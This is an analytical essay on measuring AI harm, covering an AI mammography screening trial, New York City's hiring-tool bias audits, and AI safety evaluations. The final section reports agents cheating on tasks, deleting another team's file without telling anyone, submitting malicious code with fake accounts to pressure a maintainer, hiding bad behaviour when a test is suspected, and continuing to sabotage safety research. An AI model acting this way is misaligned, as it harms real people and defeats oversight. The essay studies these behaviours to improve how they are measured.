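Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so the AI group had 65 more cancers in total than the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in fifty trials. The extra cases are probably tumours that would otherwise have surfaced later, at the next screening or beyond, or never. If most would have surfaced, AI screening let those women start treatment earlier, but if many would not have, it led to treatment they didn't need. The next round of screening should help to distinguish these possibilities, since the AI group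 should have fewer cancers left to find if most of the extra tumours would have surfaced anyway.

Finding harmless tumours can also raise sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening caught, which in the trial was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If the AI had found 65 extra harmless tumours and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 77.9%. The types of cancer found make this extreme case unlikely, and the AI group had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 against 48). But the interval cancer rate is the safer measure, because finding harmless tumours doesn't lower it.

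### What randomisation solves

The Swedish researchers could count the cancers in their control group, whereas Waymo had to estimate its human baseline. The trial's two groups both had an average age of 55.1, and about 2% of each had previously had breast cancer. Randomisation also balances unrecorded characteristics, apart from chance differences, which the confidence interval allows for.

Results from other countries show why randomisation matters. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that AI raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings in Denmark and that a German study found 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, so some of the gain could have come from different patients, machines or radiologists. Comparisons between countries would be even less reliable. Danish radiologists without AI found more cancers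 per 1,000 screenings than Swedish radiologists with it, probably in part because Sweden screens women from the age of 40, when breast cancer is rarer.

MASAI had a control group, but its results may not apply elsewhere because it covered one country, one AI program and one make of mammography machine, and the researchers didn't record ethnicity. It also tested a whole way of working, so its results depend on the radiologists as well as the software. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that AI-supported reading had found only about 20% more cancers among the first 80,033 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the program better, and perhaps trusted it more as they found out which recalled women had cancer. Chance could also explain the change. But if they are right about trust, it improved the results because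 it was based on evidence of the program's performance.

### A new version after the trial

The last women joined MASAI in December 2022. The researchers then waited two years for interval cancers to appear and about six months more for the cancer registry to be updated. They published the final result in January 2026. Transpara 2.1, the successor to the version they had tested, had been available to clinics since December 2024, when the two-year follow-up was due to end.

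In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the model on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. They already knew which of the women examined had developed cancer.

| Share given the highest risk score | Version 1.7 (used in MASAI) | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists had found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
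| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |

The new version is clearly better at recognising cancers that radiologists had already found without it. It is no better at recognising the interval cancers, which matter more. It raised 23 of the 200 to the highest score and lowered 24 from it. It also gave the highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, so it could lead to more false alarms. Larsen and colleagues conclude that the net benefit in practice remains unknown, because old images can't show how a radiologist would respond to the new scores.

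The MASAI result is therefore weaker evidence about version 2.1 than about version 1.7. Repeating the whole trial for every update would be impractical, since each result would arrive after the next release. A screening programme could instead run each new version on stored images first, as the Norwegian team did, and then introduce it for a random half of women. It would have data on detection and false alarms within months, and could keep counting interval cancers after that. The hospitals' image system randomised women automatically in MASAI, so the extra work might be modest.

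### What regulators require after approval

As of December 2026, US rules still rely mainly on manufacturers reporting individual events. The FDA planned to replace MAUDE with a new system, AEMS, in May 2026, but moving reports to a new database doesn't show how many patients used a device. The agency's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA aims to finalise the guidance in the fiscal year that began in October. The agency is at an earlier stage with devices that use generative AI, and in August it published a discussion paper asking for views on topics that include monitoring after approval (FDA, 2026).

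The most promising step is a contract with ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, to develop a way of evaluating AI devices in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) is based on a talk by ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, who gave no timetable and was still looking for hospitals to take part. Schabacker also questioned how much protection human review provides. A hospital can require a radiologist to look at every X-ray the AI has read, but unless it checks the results, it won't know how often this catches a serious error.

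In Europe, manufacturers must issue public safety notices when they correct a device. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a scoping review, finds that the EU's medical device regulation doesn't specify how to study AI devices. The AI Act's monitoring duties won't apply to most medical AI until August 2028.

### Is avoiding harm enough?

A mammography program that labelled every image normal would be worthless, and dangerous to anyone who relied on it, but it would cause no false alarms and might never appear in an adverse event database. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) think much of AI governance could also overlook a worthless system. They compared ten laws, standards and other instruments, including the EU AI Act, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it is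 meant to serve. Companies therefore treat the minimum standard as the goal. The paper proposes independent certification for high-stakes AI, with higher grades for stronger evidence of benefit.

The argument is convincing for medicine, because every device carries some risk and patients have no reason to accept it without some benefit. Coglianese also prefers net benefits to harm alone as the measure. But part of the disagreement disappears when harm with AI is compared with harm without it. Incident databases count the harm that AI causes, whereas MASAI counted the cancers that screening missed with and without AI, so any extra cancers that AI helped to catch would count in its favour. Measured this way, harm reduction already includes the main benefit of medical AI, though it leaves out others, such as the 48,444 readings that radiologists were spared.

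Requiring evidence of benefit lets sellers choose the measure that makes their product look best. A certificate based on MASAI's early results would have shown 29% more cancers found. The result most closely tied to harm, the rate of interval cancers, came a year later and was much less certain. The researchers had named interval cancers as their main outcome in advance, and a certifier would need to require sellers to do the same.

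The other difficulty is cost, since nobody will run a 100,000-patient trial for each of more than a thousand devices. Papakonstantinou and colleagues instead propose ranking evidence as medicine does, from expert opinion up to randomised trials, so that a product can start with a low grade and earn a higher one. Each grade would have to apply to a particular version, or Transpara 2.1 would inherit the grade that version 1.7 had earned. Lee and colleagues suggest a stricter option, in which regulators clear a device for a limited time and the clearance lapses unless the manufacturer produces data confirming that the device works.

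## New York City's hiring law: what audit findings show

Finding out whether a hiring tool turns away too many women requires comparing its results across groups, because a single rejection isn't enough evidence. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias in this way every year and to publish the results. The published audits contain hundreds of figures on how different groups fare, but they don't show whether discrimination has fallen.

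### What the law requires

Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or AI to score, rank or classify people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion. The law does not cover software that searches CV banks or invites people to apply, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

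The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, the law applies to a company that gives a tool's score 50% of the weight in its decision, an interview 30% and references 20%. It doesn't apply to a company that uses the same tool, with the same biases, but gives the score 40% and the interview 60%, as long as the score can't overrule the interviewer.

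The employer is responsible for the audit, even if it rents the tool from a vendor. A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use. The auditor must be independent of both the employer and the vendor, but the city doesn't approve auditors. On its website, the employer must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

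### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 30% of men and 20% of women, the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Auditors calculate it for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The law doesn't require them to look at age or disability.

US employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, usually warranting a closer look. Local Law 144 has no such threshold. It allows an employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.67 to publish the result and keep using the tool, though other laws still forbid discrimination.

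Requiring a minimum ratio would also have caused problems, because the ratio can rise without helping anyone. If the employer in the example advanced only 25% of men, the ratio would rise to 0.8 even though no more women advanced. The ratio also doesn't account for qualifications, so it may be low for reasons other than discrimination, or high even when the employer discriminates against a better-qualified group.

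When a tool gives scores, auditors calculate the share of each group scoring above the median. But few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 540 men and 460 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is 0.85. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, the top 200 applicants will include about 117 men and 83 women, a ratio of 0.71. An employer that interviews only those 200 would breach the four-fifths rule while publishing an audit that appears to satisfy it.

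### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search of 391 employers by 155 Cornell University students in autumn 2023. The students looked for audits as a determined job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

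The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use such a tool, or may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It may also never have heard of the law, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell a violation from an exemption, so they can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

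Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that employers published were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Employers with low ratios have a financial incentive not to publish them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost much more, and plaintiffs can use a low published ratio as evidence.

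A modest difference in employers' willingness to publish can make the public audits unrepresentative. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools and half get an impact ratio below 0.8. If ten of the 50 employers with ratios of at least 0.8 publish their audits, and one of the other 50 does, ten of the 11 public audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8.

### What the city found and what the state found

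In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reported on how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city department responsible for enforcement had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which was available to help.

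If all 17 are real violations, the city caught about 6% of them at best. This is a striking failure of inspection, but it is weak evidence of how common violations are. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so neither check covered employers that had published none. The 17 problems also concern matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the posting of results, and an employer could get all of these right and still have an impact ratio of 0.5.

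The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to test how it handled complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells the bias audits that the law requires. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would have seen little evidence either way, since most of the test calls never reached it.

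The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations nobody complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the state identified.

Enforcement may become stricter. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026, and the department now has more money and staff. His first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026). The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn he set out an AI strategy that stresses enforcing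 existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In August, however, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still writing about "enforcement gaps" in Local Law 144.

Stricter enforcement may bring more fines and more published audits, but neither would show that applicants were being treated more fairly.

### Inside the published audits

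The largest study of the audits themselves is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025). The team spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit it could find up to November 2024, and ended with 116. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Much of the gap between this figure and the earlier study's nine in 386 comes from counting audits instead of individual ratios. An audit contains many ratios, one for each group and combination. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8 and an audit contained 20 independent ratios, about 38% of audits would have at least one low ratio. The reported share of audits that show bias therefore depends partly on how many groups each audit compares.

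All the ratios below four-fifths involved race, alone or combined with sex. In 41% of these cases, the disadvantaged group was non-white and the comparison group was white. The other cases showed no clear pattern.

Some of the ratios don't describe real applicants. When an employer has too little data, the law allows the audit to use "test data" instead, and 16% of the audit reports did. The city sets no standards for this data. In some audits, the scores came from a random number generator, so any differences between groups were due to chance and showed nothing about the tool.

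In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 known Asian applicants and 45% of the most selected group, giving a ratio of 0.89. Another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Asian and the tool rejected every one, the true rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio 0.59. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.33. Under extreme assumptions like these, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% could have been.

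Employers may also rely on an audit that pools data from many users of the same tool, if they contributed data to it or are using the tool for the first time. Pooling can hide one employer's discriminatory use of the tool, as in this invented example.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One employer | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Nine other employers | 270 of 900 | 270 of 900 | 1.00 |
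| Pooled audit | 310 of 1,000 | 290 of 1,000 | 0.94 |

All ten employers can publish the 0.94. Something like this may already be happening. Gerchick and colleagues found that different companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted identical audit results for tools from the vendor HireVue, but they couldn't establish why.

Companies still make large claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Job seekers who believe these claims may trust the tools more, much as people in the certification experiment trusted AI more when it carried a label.

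### No baseline, and no hires

Even a perfect set of audits would not show that the law had reduced discrimination, because employers did not have to measure impact ratios before it took effect and so there is no baseline. Yearly audits could show a trend since 2023, but only 13 of the 25 audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for that year had a counterpart for 2024. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to cover the same period as the year before. Others mixed old and new data, and few gave enough detail to show whether the tool had changed. Several organisations had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier results survive only if somebody saved a copy.

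The audits also lack a baseline for human recruiters, since no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for people who read CVs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some New York employers were avoiding the tools altogether. The law has helped these employers' applicants if their recruiters are less biased than the software and harmed them if the recruiters are more biased, but the audits can't show which is true.

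The audits also cover only the tool, though people usually make the final decision. Suppose a tool advances 50% of men and 45% of women, a ratio of 0.90. Managers then hire 10% of the men it advances and 5% of the women. Overall, 5% of male applicants and 2.25% of female applicants get a job, a ratio of 0.45, but the published audit would include only the 0.90 ratio.

The law's defenders could reasonably say that its purpose was transparency, which would help applicants avoid biased employers and push vendors to compete to be fairer. This depends on applicants finding and understanding the audits. The Cornell students often failed to find an audit after clicking through an average of 19 pages, and none of the reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. So far the clearest beneficiaries are researchers and regulators, who now know of some tools that deserve investigation.

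### Governance value and risk reduction

An audit can improve how an organisation is run without making harm less likely. In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tried to separate the two effects in a stress test of the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide from the US standards agency NIST. Their evidence needs careful handling because no real organisation took part. GPT-5.5 wrote 120 responses in the role of an employee at a lender that used either a conventional credit-risk model or an AI assistant for its underwriters. The roles ranged from a top executive to the person in charge of the system. A language model then scored the responses.

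All 120 responses turned the framework into sensible tasks for the role. In only 57 did the tasks improve the organisation's ability to notice a problem, decide what to do or correct it, which the researchers call governance value. Of those, 22 also explained convincingly how the risk would fall, and 17 of the 22 concerned the conventional model. All 30 of the top executive's responses showed governance value, compared with three of the 30 from the system's owner. The owner is likely to see problems first but has little power to act.

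These figures describe how one model portrayed office life and how a model scored the results. They don't measure the framework's success rate, and nobody measured harm to borrowers. The gap between executives and system owners is also partly a result of the scoring, which gave credit for governance value only when a response connected the work to someone with authority.

The distinction is still useful for Local Law 144. If a personnel officer receives an audit with an impact ratio of 0.6, the audit has governance value because the employer has learned something. Applicants benefit only if someone with the authority changes the tool, changes how managers use it, or replaces it with something fairer, and the law requires no action after the audit is published. The city could ask every employer with a low ratio what it changed, then check whether the change worked. Findings from the outside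 auditors that frontier AI developers have agreed to hire will need the same kind of follow-up.

### Measuring discrimination directly

An auditor can check whether the tool itself has changed by keeping a set of past applications and running each new version of the tool on it, as the Norwegian researchers did with old mammograms. If the ratio for women rises from 0.75 to 0.85, the tool must have changed, because the applicants are the same. In an ordinary yearly audit, the ratio could also rise because a different mix of people applied.

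Paired test applications can also cover human decisions. Researchers invent two applicants who match in everything relevant to the job but have names that suggest a different race or sex, then send both applications to the same employer. Suppose they send 2,000 pairs, and employers invite both applicants in 300 pairs, only the white applicant in 120, and only the black applicant in 80. The invitation rates are 21% for white applicants and 19% for black applicants. If employers treated the two alike, a split as uneven as 120 to 80 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred trials. The impact ratio is still 0.90, well above four-fifths, even though the paired applicants are equally qualified.

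To show that a law reduced that gap, researchers would need to send test applications before and after it took effect, ideally in a comparison city too. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the gap from two percentage points to one, they would need roughly 16,000 pairs of applications each time in New York alone, and more to allow for changes in the comparison city. Sending so many fake applications would waste a great deal of recruiters' time. Running matched pairs through the hiring software takes much less effort, and a city could require vendors to allow it, though this would test only the software. For the rest of the process, employers could publish selection rates at every stage up to the job offer, using records that many already hold.

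A city planning a similar law could collect baseline data before the law takes effect. New York can no longer do that, but if its promised enforcement is still at an early stage, tests run now could provide a baseline for judging whether stricter enforcement makes hiring fairer.

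## Model safety tests: when a better score means less risk

Running matched job applications through hiring software is a simple safety evaluation. The tester sets up a situation, lets the system act and counts how often it does the wrong thing. Developers and outside organisations use the same method to test AI models for many behaviours besides bias, such as cheating, helping with weapons or attacking other people's computers. The results are early warnings and only a proxy for harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

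### How testers arrive at a failure rate

A tester writes scenarios in which the model could fail, then runs the model through each one several times, because the same model can respond differently to the same instructions. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another AI model, decides whether each run was a failure. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs. Unlike the editors of an incident database, the tester knows both numbers, but the runs cover only scenarios the tester chose.

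The security company Gray Swan launched a public set of 17 such tests in December 2026. One of them, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent cheats when it passes the check for completing a task without doing what the user wanted, or does something it shouldn't in order to pass. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and ran each version of a scenario five times.

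| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too wide to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the model could be nearly as well behaved as GPT-6.2 Astra or nearly as bad as Gemini 4 Neon.

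The best score, GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8%, probably reflects only a few instances of cheating. If each scenario had only one version, each model would have had 125 runs, and 0.8% would be exactly one run. Other scores don't fit that total (4.1% would be 5.1 runs), so some scenarios must have had several versions. By the rule of three, even a model that never cheated in 125 runs could have a true cheating rate of up to 2.4%.

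The rate also leaves out how often real work gives an agent the chance to cheat. Suppose one task in a thousand does. Over a million tasks, an agent that cheats at 62.8% of its chances would cheat 628 times, and one that cheats at 0.8% would cheat 8 times. If one task in ten offered a chance, the totals would be 62,800 and 800. The test is therefore useful for choosing between agents, but much less useful for predicting how much the chosen agent will cheat.

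A model that rarely cheats does not necessarily do well on other tests. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while working. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting these attacks, although they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How much effort a safeguard withstands

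Failure rates are harder to interpret when somebody is trying to make the model fail. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against helping with chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, about 50 would give an even chance of at least one success against Astra, and about 12 would against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures and developers can block their accounts.

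Test results also depend on the attackers' skill. In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, about a quarter of participants (1,179 of 4,508) broke a model's safeguards at least once. An average over all attempts is a poor measure of what the best attackers could do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, therefore also measures how much expert effort it takes to defeat a safeguard. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of evaluations and found that this effort had risen steeply between some models released only months apart. AISI's experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The increase is progress, because a safeguard that takes hours to defeat deters casual misuse and gives the developer time to notice. But the effort also depends on the attackers' tools, so an unchanged safeguard can become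 easier to defeat when attackers automate their work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that worked against the best-defended systems.

### From a better score to less harm

A lower failure rate means less harm in the world only if four things are true:

1. The test measures the property it is named after.
2. The model behaves the same way in use.
3. The failures that testers count cause real harm, or lead to it.
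4. People don't switch to a worse model.

A score can improve without any benefit to the public if even one of these is false.

### What the test measures

Researchers call a test valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in 2025 and found that many set out to measure abstract qualities, such as harmlessness, without clearly defining them. Only about 16% of those reviewed used statistical methods to compare models. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, relay a similar criticism of fairness measures, that people often treat one formula as if it were fairness itself. The impact ratio in New York's hiring audits has this problem, since it can rise when an employer simply rejects more men.

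Cheating also makes tests of ability less valid. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating. A regulator who used the pass rate to judge how dangerous these models were would have overestimated their skill at the tasks and missed their tendency to break the rules.

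Earlier audits of similar tests had found much less cheating. NIST found it in 0.3% of the records from a cybersecurity benchmark, and another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These figures have different denominators and cover different models, so they aren't directly comparable with the newer study's. But the newer study's researchers audited all 1,518 runs individually, so more thorough checking may explain part of the difference, as with developers' searches of their own records.

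*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. Because human inspectors and AI graders can both be unreliable, the test includes planted opportunities to cheat, and a program detects when a model takes one, much as staged break-ins check a developer's monitoring. The count of how often models take these opportunities should be dependable, though a model could still cheat in other ways.

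Graders can also find failures that aren't there. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) found that a standard automated metric counted 40% of attacks on one model as successful, but a researcher who read the responses found no usable harmful content in any of them. Regulators should therefore check what a "failure" contains before restricting a model because of its score.

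### Behaviour when the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently in a test it recognises than in real use. The best recent evidence comes from a test that went wrong in July 2026, when AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no harm resulted.

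In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations, where they could safely vary the details. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person didn't lower the attack rate.

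Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays, but they said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. The attack rate alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of runs when it believes the situation is real and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a fifth of runs, its overall attack rate is 16.4%. If a new version suspects a test in four-fifths of runs and is otherwise identical, the rate falls by about two-thirds, to 5.6%, even though the new version is just as dangerous in real use.

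Comparing only the runs in which neither version mentions a test would help, but a model can treat a run as a possible test without mentioning it. More realistic scenarios would also help but are hard to build. When AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, the agent identified the institute by name despite the precautions and inferred who was operating it.

Awareness of a test could also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nobody real would suffer, it might behave better outside a simulation. The original incident is strong evidence against relying on that, since the software maintainer was real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes its victims are simulated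 is dangerous to real people.

Anthropic has a better reason for thinking that such tests overstate the risk in ordinary use. It argues that its own models' break-ins are unlikely to recur when nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and that its released products have safeguards that the tests lacked. This is less reassuring about customers who use the model for security work, where instructions to attack something are normal.

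Instructions can greatly change the same model's results on the same task. In the study that Kouremetis describes, the researchers told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, then tried sterner warnings, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. If a company's staff give their agents looser instructions than the tester did, the agents could cheat several times as often as the published score suggests.

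Rare or calculated misbehaviour is harder still to test for. In spring 2026, AISI checked whether models would continue an ongoing attempt to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution because models were becoming more aware of evaluations and the scenarios covered few kinds of misbehaviour. Its earlier tests had found no sabotage, but AISI warned that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success, so a clean record could mean only that the model never saw a good enough opportunity.

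### Whether the failures matter

The argument for measuring cheating on small tasks is that it is a sign of more serious problems. Cawley (2026) repeats this argument in the headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports it. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026, which found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. The models that broke into Hugging Face were also looking for a way to cheat on a test. Both examples make it reasonable to monitor how often models cheat, but neither shows how much real harm a regulator could prevent by halving the rate.

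User reports give a rough idea of the harm AI failures cause outside tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to classify them. Of 3,607 reports, 40.7% describe negligible damage, 38.1% minor, recoverable losses, 17.1% damage that was costly to recover from, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm. Only 6.0% of the reports fall under reward hacking, while 17.2% concern destructive actions and 43.4% overeager agents that did more than the user had asked.

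Nobody has verified these reports, and they come mostly from places where programmers talk to each other. Users are also much more likely to notice a missing folder than a faked result, so reward hacking is probably more common than its share of the reports suggests. Still, the figures show why testers should record how severe each failure is. Suppose one agent fails in 10 of 100 runs and causes serious damage in 1, while another fails in 4 of 100 and causes serious damage in 3. The second agent has the lower failure rate but causes serious damage in three times as many runs.

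Most existing measures don't go that far. Rismani and colleagues catalogued 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023, and tried to connect each measure to a hazard and a harm. For example, a loan system that approves one group far less often than another is a hazard, and being refused a loan is the harm. They found that 57% of the measures assessed the model and 43% assessed its output, with some overlap, while only 25% assessed how people interact with that output. Many measures were disconnected from where people experience harm, and they often lacked guidance on what result should prompt a change to the system.

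The same catalogue contains 84 measures of trust, more than for seven other principles combined, including avoiding harm. The comparison is slightly unfair, because measures of fairness and privacy also concern kinds of harm, and the catalogue predates most of today's safety tests. Still, computing researchers, like governments, seem to have found trust easy to measure.

### Whether people switch to another model

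A safer model reduces harm only if people use it. Suppose one model handles 80% of risky tasks and fails in 10% of them, while a rival handles the other 20% and fails in 40%. The overall failure rate is 16%. The first developer then halves its model's failure rate to 5%, but the new safeguards make the model slower and more likely to refuse, and a quarter of its users leave for the rival, which now handles 40% of the tasks. The overall failure rate rises to 19%, even though the first model's score improved and the rival's stayed the same.

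Users can switch from a safer model to an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. People with bad intentions have the strongest reason to switch, and once they have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it.

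Strong safeguards on the leading models are still useful. Half a year's delay gives software companies time to fix the flaws that the newest models can find, and most people won't switch products to escape a safeguard they never encounter. But a regulator needs to track failures across all the models in use, weighted by each model's usage.

### When the score becomes the target

A score often becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve it. Researchers call this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about monetary policy in the 1970s. A developer can raise a test score by training on questions that resemble the test, or by fixing the exact failures a tester found but not similar ones.

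Safety scores can also improve without anybody working on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) combined models' results on standard ability tests into a single measure of general capability, then compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores closely tracked capability. A developer that had only built a more capable model could therefore present it as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to.

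Some of that improvement is worth having, since a model that gives fewer false answers because it knows more is better for its users. But a government shouldn't credit its rules with all of it. If models of a certain capability typically score 85 on a safety test, and a new one scores 88 where its predecessor scored 70, at most 3 of the 18 points gained need any explanation beyond general progress.

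Later evidence suggests that this criticism applies less to cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, and that more capable models tried to as often as less capable ones. It concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model. Newer models haven't always improved. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's previous models. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the best score in Gray Swan's test, but that test covers ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the problem AISI found.

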